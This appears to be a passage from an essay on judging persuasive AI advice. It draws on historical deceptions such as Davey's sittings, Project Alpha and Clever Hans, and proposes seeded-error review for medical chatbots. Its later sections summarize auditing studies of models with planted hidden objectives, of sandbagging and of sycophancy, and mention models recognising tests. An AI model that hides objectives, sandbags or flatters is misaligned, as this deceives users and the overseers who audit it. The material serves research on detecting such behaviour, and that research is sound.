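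The magicians did much worse at predicting what impresses people. The researchers described a trick in which a spectator thinks of a number and the magician names it. They asked the magicians how impressed the spectator would be if the number had to lie between 1 and 4, between 1 and 10, and so on, up to any number. The magicians expected the trick to become much more impressive as a lucky guess became less likely. But in an earlier experiment, the range made hardly any difference to how spectators rated videos of the trick. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that spectators never thought the magician was guessing. The comparison is imperfect because the magicians only imagined the trick that the spectators watched.

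Earlier experiments on forcing, which means making someone pick a particular card while they believe the choice is free, had similarly mixed results. Magicians predicted very accurately how often people would take a card placed in a convenient position. For another force, they thought the delay between the deceptive move and the spectator's choice mattered most, but it had no effect.

Kuhn and colleagues accept that magicians are experts at manipulating what people perceive and do, but reject the claim that they have special insight into the mind. A magician can perform a trick without correctly understanding why it works. A magician's explanation can also be part of the act, since some mind-reading performers credit psychology for effects they produce in other ways. An evaluator seeking a magician's help would therefore do better to ask for a demonstration than to ask why the trick works.

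These results don't show whether magicians are good at detecting other people's tricks. The surveys asked them about audiences and methods. A magician could be wrong about what impresses spectators and still notice someone secretly moving a foot in the dark.

Knowing that a magician is at work may not protect the audience. Researchers at Goldsmiths, University of London, told some people that they were about to watch a magician, and those people's belief in psychic powers still rose after the performance. Similarly, readers could accept a general warning that an AI system may be persuasive and still be persuaded by its answer.

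### Professional lie detection

Police officers and judges also deal with deception for a living. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined the results of experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged, without special equipment, whether others were lying. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. People whose jobs involve detecting deception were no more accurate than the others.

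On these averages, judges label 47% of lies and 39% of true statements as lies, a ratio of about 1.2. A judgment that someone is lying is therefore about as informative as the dermatologists' switching to CORA's answer when they thought a citation supported it, which was almost useless as a second opinion.

The finding counts against choosing evaluators for their general experience with liars. Lack of feedback may partly explain it, since an officer often never learns whether a suspect was telling the truth. But most of these experiments asked people to judge a stranger's words and manner, often in a short recording and with little at stake. Houdini caught Crandon by working out which part of her body could reach the bell and putting his leg against it, rather than by studying her face.

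### From hands to text

Much of what Houdini knew does not help in judging text. An AI system has no body or clothing to search, and knowing how to palm a card or hide a thread will not help anyone spot an invented reference. Magicians learn their craft by performing for audiences whose reactions they can see within seconds. They have had no comparable practice with the errors of language models, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions there is no special reason to trust their intuitions about those errors.

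Other parts of a magician's skill depend less on sleight of hand and physical settings. When a developer demonstrates a medical chatbot, a magician who knows forcing has reason to ask who chose the examples and whether the audience could have chosen others. Before the Margery sittings, Houdini asked to approve every condition of the tests, and wanted the judges to practise at other sittings to learn how accurately each could record what he saw. These requests would make equal sense for a panel of physicians, as would a rule against accepting a developer's hospitality.

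Magicians are also used to showing that a trick can reproduce an effect, as McComas did with his staged sittings. A physician who finds a chatbot's case for one drug convincing could ask it, in a new conversation, to make the best case for a rival drug. If the second case convinces her just as much, her conviction is poor evidence for the first drug. The test has the same limit as McComas's, because a recommendation may be right even if the system could have argued for another.

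Some of magicians' craft may only partly apply to judging AI systems. Magicians avoid repeating a trick for the same audience, and in experiments people do detect tricks that depend on misdirection more often the second time. Other tricks work just as well when repeated. Similarly, asking a question again can show that a system changes its answer to suit the user, but it won't expose a false statement that the system makes every time.

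No published experiment appears to have compared magicians with domain experts as judges of AI output. An experiment could give physicians, magicians and lay people the same medical answers, some sound and some persuasive but wrong. It would need to count both the errors each group missed and the sound answers each group rejected, because a group that distrusted everything would score best on missed errors alone. A fourth group could pair each physician with a magician, to test whether the magician's suspicion helps someone who already has medical knowledge.

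## Testing the testers with planted deception

Nobody can work out how often mediums fooled scientists or magicians, partly because for most sittings nobody knows what the medium did. A planted-deception test avoids this problem by giving evaluators a known deception or flaw and checking whether they find it.

### Davey's sham sittings

S. J. Davey discovered that he could imitate some séance effects by trickery. He gave private sittings in slate-writing, the trick that had made Henry Slade famous, and the sitters wrote reports of what they had seen. Richard Hodgson, a leading member of the Society for Psychical Research, compared the reports with what Davey had done, and the results appeared in 1887.

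Hodgson's *Reply to Mr. Alfred Russel Wallace* (1893) restates that the study was meant to find out how honest, intelligent people would report conjuring. Hodgson thought that explaining Davey's tricks would be of little use in itself, because other methods existed and conjurors would invent more, and that an investigator would gain more from knowing which mistakes to expect in his own notes.

Some sitters misreported whether Davey had left the room, whether the slates had gone under the table, how long they had waited, and whether he had asked them to change places. Each of these could give him a chance to write on a slate or switch it, so a report that left one out made trickery seem impossible. Other sitters claimed to have watched without a break. A Mrs Y. wrote that she was "perfectly confident" her hand had never left the slates and that she had never lost sight of them, but Hodgson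 knew this was false.

One of Davey's tests shows how such errors build up. A sitter took a book from the shelves, apparently at random, and chose a page and line. Words from the book then appeared on a slate. Davey had decided beforehand which book he wanted the sitter to take. Hodgson describes one way to arrange this. The conjuror walks to the shelves with the sitter and tells her to take any book, but not one that anybody would take. As he speaks, he touches a conspicuous volume, then waves his hand slightly to the right, which leads her eye to a dull-looking book in an obscure position. Because she wants to choose at random, she takes it without stopping to compare titles.

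The sitter can then sincerely report that she chose freely. Her report is also likely to omit the failed attempts. At the sitting with Mrs Y.'s family, Mr Y., Mrs Y. and Miss Y. each took a wrong book before Miss Y. took the right one. Alfred Russel Wallace, going through the published records, counted ten sitters and six successes. Hodgson counted 14 choices, eight of which failed. One of Wallace's successes was Eleanor Sidgwick, a critical investigator of slate-writing. She had picked several wrong books first, and picked the right one because she could see which one Davey wanted.

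### Wallace's reply

In 1893, after Davey's death, Wallace accepted in *The Late Mr. S. J. Davey's Experiments* that Davey had performed many of his effects by clever tricks. But he believed that Davey could also read thoughts and probably had some of the powers of a medium, which occasionally contributed to his performances.

Wallace listed nine differences between Davey's sittings and his own with professional mediums. For instance, his mediums had never left the room, and only Slade had put the slates under the table. At one of his best sittings, a friend had watched from a yard behind. Wallace therefore argued that Davey's methods could not explain what he had seen.

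Hodgson answered that this missed the point, because the study had tested the sitters' testimony rather than the slates. Wallace's only evidence that his mediums had stayed in the room was his own memory, and Davey's sitters had been wrong about details like that. Wallace had written that at one of his sittings "any substitution was simply impossible". Hodgson asked why anyone should accept that statement and reject Mrs Y.'s, which was just as confident.

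At one of Davey's sittings, a confederate slipped into the dark room and played a spirit. Wallace complained in his letter that the sitters had described the locking and sealing of the door so inaccurately that they led him to suppose the phenomena were genuine. He offered this as an excuse, but it supports Hodgson's argument, because a careful reader who trusted honest witnesses had mistaken Davey's accomplice for a spirit.

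The evidence for thought-reading was also weak. In the detailed reports, Davey tried six times to reproduce a figure that a sitter had chosen, and his only success was a cross. Hodgson remembered Davey saying he had heard Miss Y. whisper "cross" to her mother.

Wallace had a better argument when he complained that Davey had repeatedly refused to perform for spiritualists with long experience of slate-writing. If experience helps people recognise a trick, the study had left out the best judges. Hodgson thought such people would be easier to deceive, and said that he and Davey had considered holding more sittings that would have shown this. Those sittings never took place, so the question remained open.

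Eleanor Sidgwick had already suggested a simpler way to settle the question. Someone would mix reports of Davey's sittings with those of supposedly genuine mediums, remove the names, and ask a spiritualist to tell which were which. The judges could have taken this blind test at home. As far as Hodgson knew, nobody ever tried it.

The study shows that an honest witness to a trick could give a report like Wallace's, so his report alone cannot rule out a trick. The study does not show what happened at any of his sittings.

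### A laboratory for bending metal

Nearly a century later, the magician James Randi planted two performers in a psychical research laboratory at Washington University in St Louis. James S. McDonnell, an aircraft manufacturer with a keen interest in the paranormal, funded the laboratory with $500,000 over five years. According to Stanley Krippner's 2016 review of *The Project Alpha Papers*, a committee of the university's scientists voted unanimously to refuse the money. The physicist Peter Phillips then agreed to direct the laboratory, after his department had debated and accepted the offer. Krippner was president of the Parapsychological Association, the field's professional body, when Randi revealed the hoax.

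The McDonnell Laboratory opened in 1979 and looked for people who could bend metal with their minds. Steve Shaw, 18, and Michael Edwards, 17, were among those who came forward. Both were magicians working with Randi, though they seemed to have no connection with each other. Randi had told them to admit the truth at once if anyone asked directly whether they were faking.

Meanwhile, Randi wrote to Phillips with advice on preventing fraud. According to *Project Alpha*, the Skeptic's Dictionary's sympathetic account of the hoax, his advice included never letting a subject change the procedure, treating capricious demands as possible preparation for a trick, and putting only one object at a time in front of a subject. He also recommended having a conjuror present and offered to come at his own expense. Phillips replied that he was confident he could run proper experiments without this help.

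Philip Hilts of The Washington Post later asked the young men how they had beaten the tests. The Skeptic's Dictionary adds Randi's account of the tags.

| Test | What the young men did | Weakness in the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a picture in a stapled envelope | Removed the staples, looked, and put them back | The subject was alone with the envelope |
| Bend a spoon or key measured beforehand | Switched the paper tags, so that an object seemed to have changed shape | Many objects lay on the table, with tags attached only by loops of string |
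| Bend a key inside someone's closed fist | Picked up the keys and bent one while nobody was paying attention | Nobody guarded the keys before the test |
| Bend a metal rod lying in a plastic mould | Bent it first, held it at an angle that made it look straight, then slowly turned it | Nobody checked the rod's shape as it went into the mould |
| Make marks on photographic film | Lifted the lens cap and took a picture | The subject could reach the camera unobserved |

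None of this required much skill. The envelope test nearly went wrong when Edwards dropped a staple in a dark room and couldn't find it. He asked to feel the envelope once more, announced what was in it, and tore it open himself so that nobody would notice the missing staple. The researchers, who had let him handle the evidence both before and after the test, scored the trial as a success.

One night the two men climbed into the laboratory through a window, bent some metal, scrubbed a footprint off the wall, and left by the door. Phillips (2017), in *Macro-PK, Real and Fraudulent*, recalls that a fellow physicist, who was not a psychical researcher, correctly told him at once that the two were frauds. But the laboratory was also investigating a claim that objects moved at night inside a locked transparent box in an empty room in Rolla, Missouri. Phillips reasoned that if he treated those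 reports as possibly genuine, he had to treat the bent metal the same way.

### What changed in 1981

In August 1981 Phillips showed two videotapes at the Parapsychological Association's convention in Syracuse, New York. The first, which Randi had supplied at Phillips's request, showed how to bend metal by trickery. The second showed Shaw and Edwards at work. Marcello Truzzi, a sociologist and conjuror who attended, describes the reaction in "Reflections on 'Project Alpha'", a 1987 article in Zetetic Scholar. Many in the audience asked how the two tapes differed and criticised the lack of controls. Charles Honorton, a prominent researcher, said such work was setting the field back many years. Randi, sitting next to Truzzi, told him he was proud of the audience's scepticism.

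The laboratory now followed much of Randi's advice. It told Shaw and Edwards that the exploratory stage was over, and when it tested them under strict controls, the effects disappeared. It published these negative results and stopped working with the pair in 1982. In *The Project Alpha Papers*, an archive of articles about the affair, Phillips (2015) points out that scientists in every field make early mistakes and correct them. He complains that most accounts of the hoax dwell on the mistakes and hardly mention the correction.

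His defence has some merit. The laboratory had planned to start informally so that it would not discard a real effect too soon, and Phillips has a letter in which Randi recommended "starting out with essentially loose controls" and tightening them gradually. When Phillips introduced his tape at Syracuse, he said that he was not claiming it showed genuine psychic effects and that he wanted advice. Michael Thalbourne, who joined as principal researcher late in 1981 and led the controlled experiments, was never deceived.

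But loose controls do harm when someone believes the results they produce. Phillips told Hilts that at one point he had been "80 percent sure" that the young men's powers were real.

### How long and how fully the laboratory was fooled

Accounts of the hoax differ widely on how much testing took place. According to *The Skeptic's Dictionary*, the pair fooled the scientists for four years, through more than 160 hours of experiments. Hilts reported more than 120 hours. *Recent Adverse Publicity on Parapsychological Research* (1983), a US government background paper that the CIA later released along with Hilts's article, says the testing lasted about five weeks. Krippner counts 13 sessions over three visits before the Syracuse convention.

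The estimates of laboratory time are compatible, because five weeks of testing at 24 to 32 hours a week comes to 120 to 160 hours. The larger disagreement is about when the deception stopped working. Randi revealed the hoax in January 1983, a little over three years after the pair arrived in November 1979, but the tricks had worked for less than two years when they began to fail after August 1981.

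The sources also disagree about what the laboratory published. Psi Encyclopedia's *James Randi* says that no academic papers claiming positive results ever appeared. In Skepchick's *No, James Randi Didn't Destroy Skepticism by Being Skeptical* (2020), the sceptic Rebecca Watson calls the researchers "sort of fooled" and says that Randi exaggerated the story in later years. She also writes that there were no peer-reviewed papers. Both accounts of the publication record are slightly too generous to the laboratory, because Phillips himself lists a short report in the convention's published proceedings as the paper in which he and a colleague described apparent psychic effects that were really tricks.

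That report was full of words like "apparently". Randi said that Phillips saw how people reacted to the two tapes, then recalled an earlier version of the report to add them. Phillips says he added them after talking to Randi and hearing a rumour that the young men were tricksters. On either account, the published version was cautious partly because of Randi, who had planted the deception.

The government paper defended the laboratory, but its main aim was to protect a secret programme at SRI, where Targ and Puthoff had tested Uri Geller. It argued that SRI's subjects were different because they had worked with the staff for a long time and had "extremely high ethical standards", although Phillips had also trusted Shaw and Edwards.

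### What Project Alpha measured

Randi called the project a serious sociological experiment, and Truzzi judged it as one. The results up to August 1981 are informative because the laboratory had the warnings it needed and still left the gaps open. The later results are harder to interpret because by then Phillips had Randi's letters and tape and had heard the rumour, which came indirectly from Truzzi. The improvement shows that the laboratory could stop tricks once it had reason to expect them, but not that it could have discovered the plant without help.

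The staff discounted even a direct warning. In February 1982 the psychologist William Braud watched through a one-way window as one of the young men appeared to handle an invisible thread. He and Krippner suspected that the pair were Randi's agents and told members of staff. One replied that the thread was habitual play-acting, and another that people who cheated sometimes had real powers as well. Neither Braud nor Krippner asked the direct question that, according to Randi, would have ended the hoax. Truzzi thought this condition silly, because good controls should work without a confession.

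Truzzi had hoped for a more ambitious experiment, in which Shaw and Edwards would go on to convince researchers who had already endorsed other metal-benders. Their success would have shown how reliable those endorsements were. But rumours had by then made the main target, the British professor John Hasted, cautious. The people most thoroughly fooled worked outside the laboratory. One of them, the psychiatrist Berthold Schwarz, wrote a monograph vouching for Shaw's powers but withdrew it before official publication. Truzzi called these victims "minnows" and objected that Discover, the magazine that announced the hoax, had used them to condemn a whole field.

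A fair test also needs someone to write down beforehand what each outcome would mean. When Randi revealed Project Alpha, he announced that a Project Beta was already under way and would fail if parapsychologists adopted strict standards. Seven months later he declared Beta a success because parapsychologists had asked magicians for help. Truzzi suspected that Randi had quietly replaced one project with another, though he admitted he could not prove it. Since nobody else had a description of Beta from before it began, Randi could decide what counted as success.

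Randi could be fooled too. Dennis Stillings, who ran a small research group in Minneapolis, sent Shaw and Edwards a fake newsletter announcing a $217,000 grant for metal-bending research. Randi responded by publicly giving a mock award for a $250,000 grant to a corporation that the newsletter had never mentioned.

### Whether such a test is ethical

Phillips objected that Randi had lied offstage to honest people and exposed them to ridicule. The laboratory reportedly spent $10,000 hosting and testing the two men. Other researchers began to suspect one another after the announcement of Project Beta, and Truzzi heard that some had postponed their work.

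The most serious complaint came from Schwarz, who said Shaw had encouraged his family to hope for a psychic cure for his gravely ill daughter. Shaw flatly denied this when Truzzi asked him, and Randi refused to respond. Whether or not it is true, the allegation shows how a planted deception can affect people who are not being tested, and Randi was not there to prevent that.

The Skeptic's Dictionary defends the hoax as necessary because parapsychologists had dismissed warnings for a century that conjurors could deceive them. Phillips himself told Hilts that it had been worthwhile, and that he felt "exhilarated" rather than foolish because he had reached the right conclusion in the end. Truzzi compared the project to companies hiring people to break through their security, but those companies agree to be tested, and the laboratory had not.

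Getting consent in advance would answer much of this objection without spoiling the test. Phillips could have invited Randi to send an impostor at some point in the next three years, and the two could have agreed on a cost limit and on who would publish the results. The staff would have been more alert than they were in 1979, but they would not have known whom to suspect.

### Flaws planted in language models

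AI researchers now run planted-deception tests by agreement. One team trains a language model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams investigate the model without being told what the flaw is. These exercises test whether investigators can find out what is wrong with the system as a whole, whereas the planted errors in the medical trials tested whether physicians would accept bad advice on a particular case.

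In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. This behavior was an extreme form of the problem behind sycophancy. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong.

Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three could examine its internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies as an ordinary customer would, did not find it.

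The fourth team was in much the same position as a physician who reviews a chatbot by reading its answers. Its failure suggests that access matters a great deal, perhaps more than skill. But only one team worked under this restriction. If one of the four teams was bound to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one.

Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave an AI agent the same kind of test, using the model from the exercise by Marks and colleagues. The agent identified the hidden objective in 13% of its investigations, and in 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many separate investigations. Today's models are much more capable than the one behind that agent, so these figures are weak evidence of what an automated investigator could do now.

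A good exercise also includes sound models, so that investigators gain nothing by calling every model flawed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by AISI, included them in a test of whether investigators could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to pick those out but could not reliably tell them from the sound models. Examining the models' internal activity was more promising than reading their answers, but it raised false alarms. Briefly retraining a model on a correct example restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the sound models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

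*AuditBench* (2026) extended the method to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring too readily to users. Sheshadri and colleagues used it to compare tools for an AI investigator. Some tools that did well when tested separately did not help the investigator find more flaws, because a tool can produce a clue without the investigator recognising what it means. Phillips's laboratory had a similar problem, with plenty of clues that nobody put together.

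### Planted flaws and natural ones

Wallace argued that Davey's tricks differed from what mediums did, so catching or missing them proved nothing about mediums. The same objection applies to all these exercises, because planted faults may differ from real ones. Hodgson could set it aside because he was studying witnesses' reports, but someone who wants to know how many real faults a panel of reviewers will miss cannot.

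Suppose a hospital adds 20 wrong answers to a large set of a chatbot's answers and asks physicians to find the errors. They find 15 of the planted errors and 30 that the chatbot made by itself. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the physicians catch 75% of errors, so the chatbot made about

30 ÷ 0.75 = 40

errors, and the physicians missed ten. But if the chatbot's own errors are only half as easy to find, the physicians catch 37.5% of them. The chatbot then made about 80, and they missed 50. The test results would look exactly the same in both cases.

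A planted flaw can be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Someone had to think of it, so investigators are likely to think of that kind of flaw too. It may leave clear traces in the training data, whereas a tendency to flatter that grew out of millions of ordinary ratings may not be described in any document. People who join an auditing exercise also expect to find something, but OpenAI's testers did not when they tried the flattering GPT-4o update.

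A planted flaw can also be harder to find than a natural one, because the team that plants it may know which checks the investigators will make and prepare for them. In *AuditBench*, the investigator's success varied greatly with the method used to train the behaviour into the model. A score therefore depends on how the flaw was planted as well as on the investigator's ability.

Using only a few planted flaws adds to the uncertainty. An evaluator who typically finds three in four would still find ten out of ten about once in 18 attempts. A failure can be more informative than a success. When evaluators miss a simple planted flaw, as Phillips's laboratory did with the switched tags, they have a specific gap to close, whether or not natural flaws are harder to find.

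## What deception-literate evaluation would add to expert review

Some people think the choice of judge matters less than the procedure the judge has to follow. The best support for this view comes from two investigations. One, in 1904, examined a horse that was said to do arithmetic. The other, in 1988, examined a French laboratory's claim that an antibody solution still had an effect after being diluted until no antibody remained. Skilled people had watched the horse and repeated the laboratory's experiments without finding anything wrong. Both claims failed once someone controlled what the participants knew.

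### A horse that answered questions

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent four years teaching his horse Hans with elementary school methods. Hans tapped his answers with a forefoot. He seemed able to add, read, work out the weekday of a date, and spell words by tapping the position of each letter in a table. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst recounted in *Clever Hans* (1911) that the horse also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made a secret code between the two seem unlikely.

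In September 1904, 13 people met to find out whether anyone was using tricks to help the horse Clever Hans answer questions. They included the circus manager Paul Busch, the director of Berlin's zoo, a physiologist who specialised in the senses, and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. Different members watched the head, eyes and hands of Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, while Busch watched all of him. Hans got nearly everything right, and nobody saw a signal. All 13 signed a statement that ruled out both tricks and "unintentional signs of the kind which are at present familiar".

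Busch, a circus manager, was a sensible choice because he knew the cues that animal trainers use. But his presence discouraged Stumpf from looking further. Stumpf later admitted that he could not believe a horse would see movements that had escaped Busch's sharp eyes.

The commission came close to working out how Hans did it. In five trials, the zoologist Carl Georg Schillings gave Hans a number and left. Von Osten, who did not know the number, then returned and asked for a sum based on it. Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the answer. Other people in the yard could have heard the number and signalled it without meaning to. The commission partly excused the failures because Schillings had twice told the horse to repeat the number. Von Osten had given another excuse in advance, warning that Hans might play a prank if he sensed that his master did not know the number.

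Pfungst, who worked at Stumpf's institute, then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. Pfungst then asked each question again, this time knowing the answer, which showed the horse was still willing to work.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody was meant to know |
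|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Next, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and in only 2 of 35 when he could not. Pfungst then noticed that Hans began to tap when von Osten bent slightly forward after asking a question, and stopped when von Osten's head jerked up a little at the right number of taps. Pfungst found that he made the same movement whenever he concentrated on the answer, whether he wanted to or not.

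Small lapses could spoil the test. Hans got four of 14 calendar questions right when the questioner did not know the answers, but the horse's keeper was present and did know them. Von Osten supplied blinders that were too small, and counted every doubtful trial as one in which Hans could not see. By that count, Hans was right about 53% of the time without seeing the questioner, compared with 24% in the trials where he certainly could not see.

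Pfungst's laboratory experience with very brief visual signals helped him spot the movement. Others found it hard to see even after Schillings told them what to look for, and many insisted that there was nothing there. But anyone could have asked Hans questions to which nobody present knew the answer, and so established that he could not count.

Stumpf thought von Osten was probably sincere. Hans had learned to watch people closely because correct answers earned him bread and carrots, much as a language model learns from approval. A physician who tells a chatbot which diagnosis she suspects is in von Osten's position, because it may repeat her own idea back to her. As with Hans, a remedy is to ask without revealing what she thinks. Unlike Hans, the chatbot may be able to answer correctly without her hints, so she would need many cases to find out how much it depends on them.

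### Coded test tubes

In 1988 *Nature* published a report by the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste that an antibody could still affect human white blood cells after he diluted it until none should have been left. The result seemed to support homeopathy. According to The Skeptic's *Is there antibody there?*, the journal agreed to publish only if other laboratories confirmed the finding and Benveniste let a team of its choosing examine his methods. Six laboratories in four countries repeated the experiments and confirmed the result.

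The team consisted of *Nature*'s editor John Maddox, the fraud investigator Walter Stewart and the magician James Randi. They spent a week on experiments at Benveniste's laboratory and then called his result a "delusion", according to The Scientist's *Criticism Builds Over Nature Investigation*. Science Frontiers, a newsletter about scientific anomalies, reported that four of the seven repetitions were positive and three negative. The three negative runs were the only double-blind ones. The investigators had coded all the tubes in those runs twice at random, so the person measuring the cells' reaction could not know what to expect.

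If blinding made no difference, there would be a one in 35 chance that the three negative results fell on exactly the three blind runs. The investigators found no evidence of fraud and attributed the positive results to autosuggestion. The effect disappeared when the person measuring it did not know which tubes should show it, so the investigators did not have to catch anyone cheating, as Houdini had to with Crandon.

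Benveniste replied that none of the three investigators had any experience in immunology, according to Science Frontiers (1988). They didn't, but coding test tubes doesn't require knowledge of immunology, and Benveniste's own staff supplied that knowledge. A better objection is that there were only three blind runs. If a real effect appeared in 60% of runs, all three would fail about 6% of the time.

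According to a first-person account from Benveniste's side, published in The Anomalist, ten researchers later confirmed the effect in various biological systems, often in blind experiments. Replication is the right kind of reply, although the effect has never won general acceptance. The visit also turned research into "desperate repetition", according to the same account. Of 200 experiments before the visit, 24 had explored something new, but the comparable figure afterwards was six. Even a justified challenge can take up much of a laboratory's time.

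The earlier confirmations did not settle the matter, because laboratories that all measure in the same way can share a bias. Similarly, a second physician who reads the same persuasive answer as the first may make the same mistake.

### A proof that need not persuade anyone

In a few subjects, an evaluator needs almost no human judgement of the argument. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading one line a second for ten hours a day would need more than 15 months to finish it. The day after its release, the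 Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), following several independent checks. The outside mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed the result with separate computer checks, which he described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof checker rejects a wrong step no matter how fluent the writing is or how famous the author. Mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement means what it is supposed to and that the proof makes no extra assumptions. But they can do this without following the argument, so accepting the proof doesn't depend on anyone finding the argument convincing.

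Nobody can write a formal proof that a frightened patient should take a particular drug. Evaluators still need people's judgement on questions like this, and have to organise those people's work so that a misleading answer influences their judgement less.

### Seven additions to expert review

Suppose a hospital asks a panel of physicians to review 1,000 chatbot answers about drugs. Deception-literate evaluation would keep the panel but change how it works, on the assumption that some answers may mislead the physicians. The table lists seven possible changes, the failure each one addresses, and the evidence from experiments with AI advice.

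| Addition | Failure it answers | Evidence with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| List beforehand how a reviewer could be misled | The physicists at Leipzig did not search Slade for a magnet | Proposal |
| Record a judgement before seeing the system's argument | An expert's agreement may only repeat the system's case | Used in experiments, but not compared with leaving it out |
| Judge claims stripped of their prose | Dr Fox's lively delivery hid how little he was teaching | Partly tested: a bare answer persuaded fewer students than a conversation |
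| Compare answers blind | Reviewers read quality into an answer because of what they know about it | Used to score answers in trials; a proposal as a check on reviewers |
| Seed errors | Nobody knows how many errors the panel misses | Tested on physicians in trials; a proposal as a routine part of review |
| Give ground-truth feedback | Slade's sitters usually never learned how the writing appeared | Tested on students and online participants, with mixed results |
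| Reward a reviewer for finding fault | OpenAI's testers had misgivings, but nobody turned them into a finding | Proposal |

The list should be specific enough to check. The panel might write that the chatbot could cite a passage that covers the right drug but not the dose, or that the developer could have chosen the questions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar list for the company's own models, which includes the possibility that they recognise tests more often than the company believes. A magician could help write the list, because someone has to think of a trick before anyone can check for it. The panel also has to act on the list, since Phillips had Randi's warnings and still left the gaps open.

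A physician can write down the dose she would give before she opens the chatbot's reply. The hospital can then count how often its reviewers change their answers after reading the reply, and check whether they were right to. Without the record, a physician might believe she had agreed with the chatbot all along. Recording an answer does not stop reviewers from changing their minds. All the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had recorded an answer first, and many still gave up a correct one.

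The third change is to have a person or a program reduce each answer to its claims: the drug, the dose, the reason and the source. This removes compliments and the confident tone. The reasons should stay because, unlike the one-line messages in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, they give an expert something to find fault with. Whoever prepares the claims must also avoid making vague ones more specific, or the panel will credit the chatbot with the editor's guesses.

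The hospital could run a blind comparison by putting the chatbot's answers and those of its own physicians into the same format and mixing them. It could also include some answers that the chatbot wrote about other patients, to see whether reviewers find them just as apt. Blinding hides where an answer came from, but a well-argued error can still persuade a reviewer who doesn't know its source.

The reviewer who looks for faults should not have chosen the chatbot or depend on its developer. Houdini's case shows that a person who has promised to expose a fraud also needs watching. Paying the reviewer for every complaint would encourage bad ones, so the hospital could pay only for faults that somebody else confirms and deduct something for mistaken complaints.

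### Estimating how many errors the panel missed

The hospital adds 20 answers it knows are wrong to the 1,000 the chatbot wrote. The panel finds 12 of them, or 60%. With so few seeded errors, the 95% interval is wide, from about 36% to 81%.

The panel also reports 30 errors that the chatbot made itself, and the hospital confirms them. If these were as easy to find as the seeded ones, the chatbot made about

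30 ÷ 0.60 = 50

errors, so the panel missed 20. Using the ends of the interval instead gives a total of about 37 or 83, so the panel may have missed as few as seven or as many as 53. If the hospital had seeded 100 errors and the panel had found 60, the interval would shrink to about 50% to 70%, and the total would be between 43 and 60.

More seeded errors would not help if the chatbot's own errors were harder to find. Suppose that some of them are plain slips, which the panel finds 60% of the time, but that others come with a persuasive argument and the panel finds only 20% of those. The 30 reported errors might then break down like this:

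| Kind of error | Reported | Share found | Actual number | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain slip | 24 | 60% | 40 | 16 |
| Persuasive error | 6 | 20% | 30 | 24 |
| All | 30 | | 70 | 40 |

The hospital would still estimate 50 errors, but the chatbot would have made 70, and the panel would have missed twice as many as the hospital thought. Persuasive errors made up 43% of all errors but 60% of those the panel missed. The underestimate is systematic, not just bad luck in the choice of seeds, because whatever makes an error persuasive also makes reviewers miss it. If the developer then uses the panel's reports to correct the chatbot, the next version will tend to make fewer plain slips, and a larger share of its remaining errors will be persuasive, making the old 60% detection rate even more misleading.

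The hospital could seed persuasive errors too. It could instruct a language model to argue for a wrong answer as strongly as possible, as Jones and colleagues did, or reuse answers that an earlier panel accepted and a later check showed to be wrong. It would need many of these seeds. If the panel found two of ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and the total number of persuasive errors, of which it reported six, could be anywhere from 11 to more than 200. A small test can show that persuasive errors are a problem, but not how many there are.

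### Costs and objections

All of this takes time. If a physician spends ten minutes on each answer, 20 seeded errors add more than three hours to her work. Somebody also has to write the errors and remove every one before it reaches a patient, so a hospital should seed them in a review and not in the advice its doctors use on the wards. Ground-truth feedback can take even more work, because the hospital has to establish the right answer to each question. This effort makes sense when a hospital is deciding whether to adopt a system for thousands of patients, but not for every answer the system gives.

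Suspicious reviewers will also raise false alarms. Suppose 50 of the chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong, and the panel flags 30 of these along with 5% of the 950 sound ones. Only 30 of the roughly 78 flagged answers are then wrong. The hospital therefore has to count false alarms too, just as some AI auditing exercises include models without a hidden flaw.

Distrust can also make people reject good advice. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists corrected 110 wrong answers with CORA's help and switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one 17 times. A warning that halved the corrections would lose 55 right answers and prevent at most 17 wrong ones. A warning about a specific problem with an answer, such as a citation that does not mention the dose, should do less harm than a general instruction to be suspicious.

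Feedback on a model's accuracy can also make people easier to mislead. When Jones and colleagues had a model argue against correct answers that students felt sure of, the students who had seen its perfect record were the most likely to give in. The feedback was accurate and their trust was reasonable, but the feedback made a rare error more damaging. Reviewers of a system that is usually right therefore need to know which kinds of question it gets wrong, as well as its overall record.

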